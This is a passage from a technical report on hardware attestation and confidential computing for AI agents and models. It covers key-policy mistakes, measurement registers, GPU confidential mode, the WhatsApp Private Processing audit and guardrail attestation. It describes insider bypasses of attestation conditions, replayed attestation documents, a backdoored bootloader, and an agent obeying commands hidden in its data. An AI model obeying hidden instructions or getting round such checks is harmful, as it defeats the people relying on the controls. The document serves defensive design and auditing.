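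A broad statement can also undo a correct condition elsewhere in the same policy. Trail of Bits published an example that gives `kms:*` to the account's "root" and allows an enclave to decrypt only if it has a certain PCR0. In a key policy, "root" means the whole account, not just the root user, so any role in the account can decrypt if its own permissions include the key. Ruiz and Vílchez López write in *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who's Checking the Enclave?* that many organisations add an attestation condition but forget to remove an older administrator statement that allows plain decryption, though they give no figures. Ruiz works at AWS, and Vílchez López works at Prowler, a company whose scanner looks for this mistake.

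AWS suggests changing the broad statement to allow everything except `Decrypt`, but an employee could still use `ReEncrypt`, which decrypts data inside KMS and encrypts it again under another KMS key. The employee could re-encrypt the agent's data key under a KMS key that has no attestation condition, then decrypt it with that key. They could also rewrite the policy. It is safer to name a specific administrator role and list the few actions it needs, or to add the Deny statement above.

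Even then, key administrators remain a weak point. Under AWS's default settings, they cannot decrypt anything themselves, but they can change the key policy to give themselves permission. The hospital that sends patient records to a company's enclave can verify that the enclave runs the right program, but an insider at the company could still decrypt the stored records directly through KMS without changing the program.

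Trail of Bits considers having the enclave download the key policy and compare it with a hash built into the image, but an administrator could change the policy a moment later. The company could prevent this with a statement that denies everyone, itself included, the right to edit the policy. AWS accepts such a statement only if the company explicitly overrides a safety check. That block may not be permanent, because AWS Support can restore access to a key that its owner can no longer manage, and Trail of Bits doubts that AWS would first check whether an enclave depended on the policy. Trail of Bits also knew of no public log of changes to key policies.

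A simpler arrangement is for the hospital to own the key. KMS lets one account give another account's role access to a key, so the hospital could put the attestation condition in its own policy and let the company's enclave decrypt if it meets that condition. The company's administrators could not then edit the policy. The hospital would have to approve every new version of the program and could refuse any of them.

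A policy condition can also check too few measurements. On whole instances with NitroTPM, a policy that checks neither PCR12 nor PCR7 may let an account operator change the kernel's boot command line without losing access to the key, according to Miggo's vulnerability entry.

Permission to encrypt needs as much care as permission to decrypt. Someone who can call `Encrypt` or `GenerateDataKey` can encrypt their own file and substitute it for the real one, and the approved agent will decrypt it as usual. If the company kept the agent's instructions in such a file, outside the measured image, an attacker could replace them without changing any register. The company needs this permission to prepare its data, but Trail of Bits advises revoking it afterwards. KMS also lets customers attach a label, the "encryption context", to encrypted data, and decryption fails unless the request gives the same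 label. This prevents an attacker from swapping two genuine files, provided the attacker cannot also choose the label the enclave sends.

The enclave also has to check that it is using the right key. An encrypted data key includes a reference to the KMS key that protects it, and an attacker may be able to alter this reference. A malicious parent instance could then make the enclave use a KMS key with no protection. Trail of Bits recommends building the full identifier of the correct key into the image, where PCR0 covers it, and comparing it with the identifier in each reply from KMS.

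KMS ignores the `nonce` and `user_data` fields and accepts any attestation document up to five minutes old. Because nothing in the document ties it to one request, a malicious parent instance can copy it and attach it to its own requests until the five minutes are up. The parent can't read the replies, because KMS encrypts the secret part with the enclave's public key, but it can pass them to the enclave at the wrong moment and confuse the program. Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave open its own encrypted connection to KMS, so that the parent cannot see or change the requests.

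The lack of a nonce is more dangerous if a key server doesn't encrypt its replies this way. If the server sent a readable password or access token in response to a valid document, anyone with a copy of the document could use it to get the same password or token.

Some checks happen only after the secret has been released. Ruiz and Vílchez López describe a scan of CloudTrail records for requests in which PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 are all zeros, which indicates an enclave in debug mode. The scan covers the previous 90 days by default. It is useful for finding a bad policy, but KMS may have released the data key weeks before the scan finds the request. The same problem arises if the parent instance gives an agent its passwords at startup and a verifier examines the attestation document later. If the document then fails verification, someone can only change the passwords.

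### Approving an image or approving a signer

If a policy names an exact PCR0, KMS refuses each new version until someone edits the policy. During the changeover, the policy can list both the old and new values. Frequent releases require a person or automated system to have regular permission to edit the policy, and an insider would need that same permission to bypass it.

A condition on PCR8, the signing certificate, avoids these edits, so the company can restrict policy editing much more tightly. But KMS then accepts whatever the holder of the signing key signs, which could be an unfinished test build or a version with a backdoor. It also still accepts last year's version with a known security flaw, because the certificate hasn't changed.

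Neither register shows where the enclave is running. Anyone who has a copy of an image can start an enclave with the same PCR0 on another instance, as Ruiz and Vílchez López point out. The caller still needs credentials for a role that the policy allows, so `Principal` should never be a wildcard in a statement of this kind. A condition on PCR3 also checks the parent instance's role, which makes it harder for an attacker to run a genuine image on their own machine, where they could spy on it more easily. Ruiz and Vílchez López report that AWS recommends PCR3 and PCR8 together as the most flexible combination.

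The risk of PCR8 depends on who can use the signing key. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation*, written with the digital-asset company Fireblocks, describes a system in which no single developer can use it. Fireblocks builds its images inside another enclave, the Enclave Builder. The builder compiles a version of the source code only after several maintainers have signed their approval of it. It then sends its own attestation document to a secrets store, which releases the signing key only if the measurements match. Fireblocks makes the builder's image once, on a tightly controlled machine with no network connection.

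### Where reference values come from

The build tool supplies reference values, and anyone can recalculate the hash from the finished image. But few people can tell what a compiled program does by examining it, so a customer or auditor also needs to know which source code produced those values.

A reproducible build solves this problem, since anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* shows how to make one. The developer fixes the version of every component, including the compiler, and removes sources of variation such as timestamps and the order of files. An outsider can then rebuild the enclave image, calculate its register values and compare them with those in an attestation document. AWS's example produces one PCR0 value for Intel and AMD processors and another for Arm processors, so a verifier that accepts both kinds of machine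 needs two reference values for the same source code.

Rebuilding an image to check its measurements is hard in practice. *Securing our software supply-chain better with reproducible builds for enclaves* describes how Monzo, a British bank, tried to do this for a system that runs in Nitro enclaves and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Monzo wanted a second engineer to be able to rebuild each image and check that the first had not altered it. It began with Docker and fixed version numbers, which produced consistent register values. But a build step could still download a file from the internet, and if that file changed, so would the hash. Engineers also struggled to list everything that had gone into an image, which became a pressing problem after attackers put a backdoor into XZ, a widely used compression tool.

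Monzo switched to Nix, a build system that can work offline and requires a hash for every download. It also stopped using AWS's image-building command, which puts a timestamp in each file, and instead called AWS's underlying libraries directly. Two people building the same image can now get identical files. The kernel and the init program still came from AWS as prebuilt binaries.

Sometimes a program has to recognise other copies of itself, for example when two enclaves jointly approve a payment. The developer can't build the expected measurement into the program, because the measurement is a hash of the program's image and inserting it would change the hash. AWS and Fireblocks propose a "notary", a separate service that stores approved measurements and gives them to enclaves as they start. The notary could, for example, require signatures from three of five authorised people before accepting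 a new measurement.

Reference values can also come from a transparency log, a public record that the publisher can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes one for the servers that handle AI requests from iPhones and other devices. Apple logs the measurements of every production release, and a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match the log. If Apple made a special version to spy on one person, it would have to log that version, where researchers could find it, or the person's device would reject servers running it.

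A log entry doesn't mean anyone has examined the software. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, so a phone may send data to a version that no outside researcher has seen. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar service, with a log that the internet company Cloudflare maintains. Meta makes its programs available to selected researchers but keeps the AI models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private. Outsiders can check only that the hashes of these private components are in the log. Meta also acknowledges that this is a simple log without a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that would make deletions mathematically detectable. Users therefore have to rely more on Cloudflare to keep the record honestly.

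### Withdrawing an old version

When a developer finds a security flaw in an approved image, the approval has to end. In KMS, the owner removes the image's PCR0 from the policy, and the change takes effect after a short delay. This step is easy to forget, so Prowler's scanner compares the values in each policy with a list of current releases. With PCR8, the owner can't remove approval for one image alone, because all images signed with the same certificate share the same value. One solution is to sign the new version with a new certificate and replace the old PCR8 in the policy with the new one, which blocks everything signed with the old certificate.

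Removing an approval does not take back a key that KMS has already released. A flawed agent that is still running keeps its data key in memory and can still read the database. Trail of Bits also warns that replacing the KMS key with a new version, a routine precaution, does not make older data keys unusable. To exclude the old agent permanently, the company must re-encrypt the database with a new data key and delete the copies encrypted with the old one. The company cannot control data that the agent has already copied elsewhere.

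Meta gives every approval an expiry date. The basic virtual machine image, which changes weekly, expires after some weeks, and AI models expire after some months. An attacker who could set back a server's clock might keep an expired version in use, so Meta's servers rely on a processor counter that the hypervisor can't influence. For urgent cases, Meta also publishes a revocation list every three hours. Each server must include a signed copy in its attestation, and the signature is valid for 24 hours. A server could hide a new revocation by presenting an older list, but only for about a day.

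### Who else can check

KMS is only one possible checker. In the Apple and Meta systems, the user's own device checks the server before sending it anything. A model developer can similarly check the software on a customer's machines. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which the customer receives encrypted model weights, and a key broker gives the key only to an approved program running with the approved startup options.

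Other programs can also check the measurements. In the Fireblocks system, two enclaves approve a payment. They exchange attestation documents, and either can end the exchange if it doesn't recognize the other's registers. When they communicate through an untrusted message queue, each puts a hash of its message in the `user_data` field, so the recipient can confirm that an approved enclave sent that exact message.

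| Who checks | What it can deny to unapproved software | What the software can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner, or the owner's device | The data | Run, and process data from people who don't check |
| Key service | Decryption keys and stored passwords | Run, and use any secrets it already has |
| Model developer | The key to encrypted model weights | Run with a different model |
| Outside service, such as a bank or another enclave | A connection, a payment or acceptance of its results | Use services that don't check |
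| Host | A machine to run on, if it checks before starting the software | Run on another host's machines |

Every checker except the host can only withhold resources that the software may need. For example, an altered agent with its own database password doesn't have to contact KMS if the database accepts ordinary passwords, so CloudTrail has no attested request to record.

The host is in a better position, because the agent always needs a machine to run on. But the host can't prevent anything with the measurements unless it uses them, and AWS's documentation describes no list that AWS checks them against. According to Ruiz and Vílchez López, AWS's API shows customers only whether an instance is allowed to have enclaves. Someone has to run a command on the parent instance to find out whether an enclave is running and whether it is in debug mode.

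The more often software needs a checker's help, the more influence the checker has over it. A data key works for as long as the enclave keeps it in memory, so one successful request may be enough for months. If the company instead gave its agent access tokens that expired after an hour, the agent would have to present a new attestation document to get each new one. If the company then removed that version of the agent from its allow-list, the agent would lose access within the hour, even though its registers hadn't changed.

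## Attestation on confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A Nitro attestation document is a statement by AWS about a machine that AWS runs. Intel, AMD and Arm build TEEs into their processor designs so that a tenant can get similar evidence without relying on the host. The processor or its firmware takes the measurements, and the certificate chain normally ends with the chipmaker.

### Intel SGX

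Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single running program. The developer has to split the application into a trusted part inside the enclave and an untrusted part outside it, as *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) explains. Splitting an AI agent this way is a lot of work if it depends on a full operating system and many software libraries.

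As an SGX enclave loads, the processor hashes its contents into a value called MRENCLAVE. Another value, MRSIGNER, identifies the key that signed the enclave. A verifier can therefore approve one exact build or any enclave from one signer, much as with PCR0 and PCR8 on Nitro. SGX has no registers that software can extend after launch. A separate enclave from Intel signs the attestation document, and the certificate chain ends with Intel.

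### Intel TDX

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, so the application needs no splitting. One register, MRTD, holds the launch measurement. Four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) start at zero, and software in the virtual machine can extend them in the same way as a TPM's registers. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describe their usual contents:

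| Register | What it usually covers |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual machine's firmware and initial configuration |
| RTMR0 | The firmware's settings |
| RTMR1 | The operating system's code, such as the kernel |
| RTMR2 | The boot command line and first ramdisk |
| RTMR3 | Events after boot, if monitoring software records them |

An attestation document takes several steps:

1. The virtual machine asks the TDX module, Intel's software for managing these machines, for a report. The request can include 64 bytes of its own data, enough for a hash that covers both a nonce and a public key.
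2. The TDX module returns the measurements with an authentication code that can be checked only on the same machine.
3. An SGX enclave called the quoting enclave checks the code and signs the report with its attestation key.
4. A certificate for the attestation key links it to another key on the machine, which Intel has certified.

### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's equivalent is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). A security processor on the chip measures the virtual machine's initial memory and signs the attestation report with one of two keys. The VCEK belongs to one chip, so a report signed with it can identify that chip. The VLEK belongs to a cloud provider, which can move workloads between its machines without changing the key. An intermediate AMD key certifies either signing key, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key.

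SEV-SNP has no equivalent of TDX's runtime registers, and Eisoldt and colleagues note that its launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware. If the company moved its approved AI agent to an SEV-SNP machine, an altered agent would start from the same firmware, and the launch measurement would be the same. A key server that checked only this measurement would give the altered agent the key to the customer database.

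Two common methods extend the coverage. In measured direct boot, the hypervisor puts hashes of the kernel, ramdisk and command line into a table inside the firmware before launch. The launch measurement covers this table, and the firmware refuses files that don't match it. If the command line also contains a hash of the disk, and the kernel checks the disk against that hash, the chain of verification extends to the agent. The other method uses a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip. It runs at a privileged level inside the virtual machine and provides registers for later measurements. The AMD report can include a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, which connects the two sets of evidence.

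As on Nitro, the report blocks nothing by itself, and AMD's slides on attestation leave the decision to the "guest owner", meaning the tenant.

### Arm CCA

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also protects whole virtual machines, which it calls realms. Each realm has a launch measurement and four registers that software can extend later. According to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), a hardware security module serves as CCA's root of trust. Many companies make processors to Arm's designs, so the top certificate usually belongs to the chip's maker.

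### How much the host still controls

With these designs, a dishonest host can't sign false measurements as AWS could on Nitro. But the host may still supply software that runs inside the TEE. Eisoldt and colleagues examined services from AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud and found that all three kept control of critical parts of the trusted software.

On AWS's SEV-SNP machines, a tenant could verify the firmware, whose source code is public, but could not replace it. Measuring the operating system required NitroTPM, which runs outside the confidential virtual machine, so the tenant again had to trust AWS's hypervisor. An AWS tool also modified the tenant's image before launch, and the tenant could not download the modified image to calculate its hash.

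Azure put its own closed-source layer between the tenant's operating system and the hardware. That layer requested the AMD report once, at boot, and stored it. A verifier could not add a nonce, so it could not tell how old the report was. Nobody outside Microsoft could rebuild the layer to obtain a reference value. These findings date from March 2025, when Microsoft was already developing an open-source replacement. A tenant should therefore check what the host adds to the virtual machine, as well as whose certificate is at the top of the certificate chain.

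### Memory encryption and what the host can see

Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that an engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. With encryption alone, the host could still replace a new encrypted page with an old one, so SEV-SNP also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page.

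Disks and network cards have traditionally been outside this protection. The virtual machine exchanges data with them through shared memory that the host can read, so it must encrypt the data first. The host still carries the network traffic, so it can see where packets go, how large they are and when they leave. It can also measure how much memory and processor time the virtual machine uses. The host could not read the instructions of the company's agent, but it could see that the agent contacted a bank every night.

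The host operator also keeps physical control of the machine and, according to NVIDIA's documentation, can "power the box off, block the network, or refuse to launch the VM". NVIDIA excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through timing and similar signals, from its threat model. AMD also excludes physical attacks on SEV-SNP, and in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), it declined to fix one that exposed encrypted data.

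### NVIDIA's confidential mode

Large AI models need GPUs, which have their own processors and memory outside the CPU's TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two solutions. The accelerator can have its own TEE, or the system can attach an ordinary accelerator to the CPU's TEE as an extension.

NVIDIA introduced its GPU TEE with the H100. It works only with a confidential virtual machine, such as one based on TDX or SEV-SNP. The GPU must compute on unencrypted data, so a hardware firewall blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of the H100's control-register space from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what most of those 1,042 fields do.

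Data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU through memory that the host can read. The two sides agree on a master secret at startup and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The sender encrypts the data, and the receiver decrypts it inside its own protected memory.

Some information still leaks. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver encrypted the content of its control commands but left most of their metadata readable. A host could read the metadata to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing it. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The researchers could not assess the main path for AI computations because its software is closed-source.

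### How a verifier checks the GPU

Each GPU has an identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. Gu and colleagues describe how a verifier inside the confidential virtual machine uses it:

1. The verifier collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, checks the chain, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
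3. It requests an attestation report, which the GPU signs with a key derived from its built-in secret and its firmware measurements.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads signed lists of reference values for them from NVIDIA.
5. It compares the report's 64 measurement records with those lists.
6. If everything matches, the tenant can set the GPU to its ready state.

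These measurements cover items such as firmware and configuration. They do not identify the AI model or the tenant's program, so a genuine H100 passes the check whatever model it is about to run. Control over the model therefore depends on the CPU's measurements of the software that loads it.

A key broker needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU before it releases the key to an encrypted model. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a program in the virtual machine collects the CPU's attestation document and the GPU's report and sends them to the broker. The broker passes them to an attestation service, which can forward the GPU report to NVIDIA and the CPU document to Intel for checking. If someone has altered the software that loads the model, the GPU report still passes, but the CPU's measurements no longer match and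 the broker withholds the key. The verifier also needs evidence that both reports come from the same machine.

Alternatively, the virtual machine itself can check the GPU and send only the CPU's document to the key server. The key server then relies on the virtual machine's check, so the measured software must include the checking program and refuse to continue if the check fails.

### Models that span many GPUs

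The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so their weights are split across several GPUs that exchange intermediate results. A single unverified GPU could expose its share of the weights, so the verifier has to check every one. The links between the GPUs need encryption too.

Support for using multiple GPUs in one confidential virtual machine is recent. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could assign only one to a confidential virtual machine. A year later, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models across eight newer B200s with encryption on NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. In their tests, encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10 to 18% and roughly quadrupled the delay for small writes from one GPU to another.

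### What confidential mode costs

Estimates of the overall slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third, depending largely on the software. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single-GPU machine from Google Cloud and ran two language models with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced total output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for Mistral-7B, a loss of 15%, and from 994 to 820 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, a loss of 17%. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower figure. The average wait for the first token rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen3.

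Asad and Grunseid, who work at the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, traced the cost on B200s to particular operations. Computation on the GPU itself was almost unaffected. But each command from the CPU to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because the command channel was encrypted. One model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

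The measured step time rose by almost exactly that amount, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and output fell by a third. The solution is to record many commands as one "graph" that the CPU submits once. In a synthetic test, confidential mode was 2.41 times slower than ordinary mode when the CPU submitted every command separately, but only 1.04 times slower when it submitted them as a single graph.

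A second problem was that confidential mode forced a common serving program, SGLang, to wait for each token to be copied back to the CPU. This alone reduced output by 34 to 39% on a single GPU, and software patches removed nearly all of the loss. After tuning, the costs were:

| Workload on B200s | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Text generation, one GPU | Under 1% |
| Text generation, four GPUs | About 1.5% |
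| Text generation, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The figures for four and eight GPUs apply to requests with long answers. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was about 14%. Similarly, *EnclaveX* (2026) found on NVIDIA's H200 that the penalty shrank as inputs and batches grew. Wang and colleagues did not profile their system in this detail, so it is unclear how much tuning would reduce their 15 to 17% loss. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start the confidential virtual machine. This time matters little for a model that runs for weeks, but more for one that restarts for every task.

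### The newest hardware

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA describes the whole rack as a single TEE, with encryption between CPUs, between GPUs and on connections to other devices. NVIDIA's attestation service can compare the rack's processors, network cards, firmware and drivers with the company's reference values. An NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, listed several challenges, including how to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance", but all the benchmarks cited above used earlier chips.

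AMD launched its competing MI400 series in 2026 (AMD, 2026). One rack holds up to 72 of the series' MI455X GPUs. According to AMD's white paper, the MI455X supports a TEE, has a hardware root of trust that blocks untrusted firmware, and can encrypt traffic between GPUs.

In the comparison below, "trusting the host" means relying on it to keep data secret and measurements accurate. The host can still switch the machine off on every platform.

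| Platform | Unit protected | Root of trust | Memory encryption | Accelerator support | Must the tenant trust the host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro enclave | Small virtual machine | AWS | Isolation relies on the hypervisor instead | None in the enclave; GPU instances can use NitroTPM | Yes |
| Intel SGX | Part of one process | Intel | Yes | Not with NVIDIA's confidential mode | No |
| Intel TDX | Whole virtual machine | Intel | Yes, with a key for each machine | NVIDIA GPUs from the H100 onwards | Only if the host adds software that the tenant can't check |
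| AMD SEV-SNP | Whole virtual machine | AMD | Yes, with a key for each machine | NVIDIA GPUs from the H100 onwards | Only if the host adds software that the tenant can't check |
| Arm CCA | Whole virtual machine | Usually the chip's maker | Yes | Depends on the chip | Only if the host adds software that the tenant can't check |
| NVIDIA confidential mode (H100) | GPU assigned to a confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA, plus the CPU's maker | On the link to the CPU; a firewall protects GPU memory | Is itself the accelerator | Same as for the CPU platform it works with |

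## What a measurement leaves out

Every platform in that comparison hashes particular bytes, usually as they load. A program's behaviour also depends on its settings, code it loads later, its input and the outside services it calls. An attestation document can therefore be genuine and match every reference value while the program does something its approver never expected.

A measurement identifies a program but does not show how it behaves, so the relying party has to trust the vendor's account of an approved program's behavior. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) calls this the most critical shortcoming of remote attestation.

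### Settings from outside the image

Most programs read settings when they start, from command-line arguments, configuration files or environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to a program). An AI agent's settings might include the address of its language model, a spending limit and whether a person must approve each payment.

In a Nitro enclave, PCR0 covers the boot command line and the settings packed into the image, but not what the parent instance sends through the local socket after boot. If the parent sends a spending limit at startup, PCR0 is the same whether the limit is $100 or $1 million. A confidential virtual machine can have more unmeasured inputs, because its host also supplies virtual disks, devices and descriptions of the hardware.

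The developer can move a setting into the image, but then every change to it produces a new reference value. The program can also accept the setting from outside and reject anything beyond a fixed range. If the setting is a dollar limit, for example, a verifier who has read the source code may know that it is at most $500 but not its exact value.

### Code that loads or changes after launch

PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 have their final values before the application runs, so they don't change if the application later downloads and runs a plug-in. They also stay the same when an AI agent writes and runs its own scripts as part of its ordinary work. If an attacker exploits a bug to run code inside the enclave, the registers still don't change, and the enclave's next attestation document looks normal.

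The runtime registers in Intel TDX can record later events, but only if the software already running measures them. Malicious code that has taken control can load more code without recording it.

### Interpreters and inference engines

An interpreter is a program that reads instructions from a file and carries them out. The Python interpreter has the same hash whether its script sorts a list or deletes a database. Inference engines such as vLLM, which run language models, similarly load a model's weights as data. If the weights and prompt are outside the measured image, the measurement registers hold the same values for a harmless model and a harmful one.

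A prompt steers an agent much as a script steers an interpreter, and agents may also follow instructions they find while working. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to process genomics data and obeys commands an attacker has hidden in the data. Measuring the agent's prompt doesn't prevent this, and nobody can approve the hash of a document the agent hasn't yet received.

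Meta deals with part of the problem in Private Processing, its WhatsApp service, by hashing models and system prompts separately from the code. The chain works as follows:

1. As in measured direct boot, the launch measurement covers the kernel and first ramdisk. The ramdisk then checks the main file system against a hash.
2. A program in that file system, the attestation agent, checks the application, models and prompts against signed entries in the transparency log.
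3. The attestation agent collects the signed entries in a bundle. It puts a hash of the bundle into the AMD report, along with a hash of the key for the user's connection.
4. The user's phone checks the report and the bundle. The server it connects to makes the same kind of check on the servers that run the models.

A new system prompt leaves the launch measurement unchanged but changes the bundle, so a phone can reject a prompt that is not in the log.

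### An agent that calls a remote model

Suppose the company's approved agent runs in a Nitro enclave and sends its questions to a large language model on another company's servers. The agent also has a small local model that screens incoming messages.

| Part of the agent | Does PCR0 cover it? | What can change while PCR0 stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program and its libraries | Yes | Their state in memory |
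| System prompt stored in the image | Yes | Nothing in the stored copy |
| System prompt downloaded at startup | No | The whole prompt |
| Weights of the screening model, stored in the image | Yes | Nothing in the stored copy |
| Weights of the screening model, downloaded at startup | Only if the program checks them against a hash in the image | Without that check, the whole model |
| Tools stored in the image | Yes | The data they fetch |
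| Remote tools, such as web search | Only the code that calls them | The tools themselves and their answers |
| Remote language model | Only the code that calls it | The weights, the provider's own instructions and every answer |
| Messages, documents and saved memories | No | All of them |

The remote model makes most of the agent's decisions, and its provider could replace it without changing PCR0. KMS would still release the key to the customer database, because the key policy refers only to the agent's image. The attestation document also contains nothing about other software on the same machine.

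Encrypting the connection helps a little. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measured program can require a particular server certificate, which shows that it reached the genuine service. The certificate identifies the provider's server but not the model that answered. To cover the model, the provider would have to run it in a TEE, and the agent would have to check that TEE's attestation before sending each question. The agent's image could then contain the model's reference values, and PCR0 would cover the requirement to check them.

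### The WhatsApp audit

Private Processing had several of these gaps before its launch. Meta hired Trail of Bits to review the service in February 2025, and six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on its design, infrastructure and code. They considered attacks from outside as well as attacks by Meta insiders with physical access to the servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

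One high-severity issue concerned environment variables. Each confidential virtual machine read configuration files and certificates from a disk image provided by its host, and nothing measured or validated this image. An insider could alter a file in it so that the machine loaded a malicious program with full administrator rights. The attestation report would still have matched, and phones would have sent messages to the compromised machine. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables and limits each value to 50 characters, with no unusual symbols. This fix validates the variables instead of measuring them, so users depend on the validation code being correct.

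AMD's launch measurement of Meta's virtual machine originally left out the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs at boot. A malicious host could supply a table that defined a fake device with access to the virtual machine's memory, including messages and keys. Meta switched to a bootloader that compares the tables with an expected hash, and the launch measurement now includes that hash.

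Meta hashed its models and prompts, but the hash covered only the files' contents and order, not their names. An insider could put a malicious file next to a genuine model, where reviewers might ignore it, and later rename the files so that the server loaded the malicious one without changing the hash. Meta left this unresolved, replying that models and prompts cannot introduce unmeasured code. That assumption was unsafe at the time of the audit because the servers loaded models from Python "pickle" files, which can contain executable code. Meta has since moved to vLLM, which does not load pickle files.

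Even a complete measurement would have been hard to interpret. Meta's engineers compiled the bootloader by hand, and one developer could replace it without a second person noticing. Hess and colleagues describe how a dishonest engineer could change it to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered bootloader would pass normal tests and its measurement would appear in the public log, but it would accept a malicious file whose hash began with the same 4 bytes. Meta has since automated its builds and now records where each component comes from. At the time of the last fix review, outsiders still could not rebuild the complete images from source.

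The consultants also found that the system did not check some of the available evidence. The virtual machines did not verify the GPUs' attestation reports, and phones did not check that the AMD reports were recent or that the firmware version in them matched AMD's certificate. Meta fixed all three problems. In total it resolved 16 issues, including six of the eight high-severity ones, and partly resolved four. The remaining eight were of low or informational severity.

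Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) attributes these flaws to the implementation rather than to the idea of a TEE, and warns that other services are likely to repeat them. It recommends measuring every input or treating it as hostile. Testing whether the system rejected deliberately bad inputs would have revealed many of the problems.

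### Attesting properties of a program

An interpreter's hash reveals nothing about the script it runs, but a measured interpreter can examine the script and report what it finds. Haldar and colleagues proposed this in 2004 as "semantic remote attestation". Ordinary attestation covers the software up to and including a trusted runtime, which in their prototype was a modified Java Virtual Machine (a virtual machine that runs portable code and does not imitate a whole computer). The relying party sends the runtime a test or a monitoring program, and the runtime attests the result.

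If attestation checks for a property, any version of an application that has the property can pass. With ordinary attestation, the relying party has to approve each version separately. Ten patches that users can install in any combination produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of one program.

The researchers tried the method on a file-sharing network similar to Gnutella, then a popular system. A monitor checked that each computer gave its own address when it announced itself and that it really had the files it offered. Without these checks, attackers could fake the messages to flood a victim with traffic. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with or without the monitor. The researchers also applied the prototype to a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. The project's server tested the speed and arithmetic accuracy of each volunteer's computer, and could use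 the results to decide what work to assign.

Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so their chain of certificates started with the operating system. Their monitor did not handle messages that passed through several computers. They also acknowledged that few existing program analysis methods tested the properties relevant to a remote server. Someone has to turn the desired behaviour into a test, which is feasible for "gives its own address" but much harder for "acts in the customer's interest".

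### Attesting that a safety check ran

Jin and colleagues' system, Proof-of-Guardrail, also uses measured code to supervise unmeasured code. A guardrail is a program that screens an AI agent's messages or actions. Developers often say their agents have one, but users can't check this, and developers may not want to publish their agents' prompts.

In Proof-of-Guardrail, a public wrapper program containing the guardrail runs in an enclave. The developer loads the private agent after the hardware has measured the wrapper. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and any tool calls through the guardrail, then requests an attestation document that contains a hash of the user's message and the agent's response. The user compares the wrapper's measurement with one calculated from the public source code and checks that the hash matches the conversation.

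Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a Nitro enclave. Verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered attestation document and all 100 with an altered response. The guardrails and the agent ran 25 to 38% slower in the enclave. Each attestation document took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave has to hold its whole system in memory.

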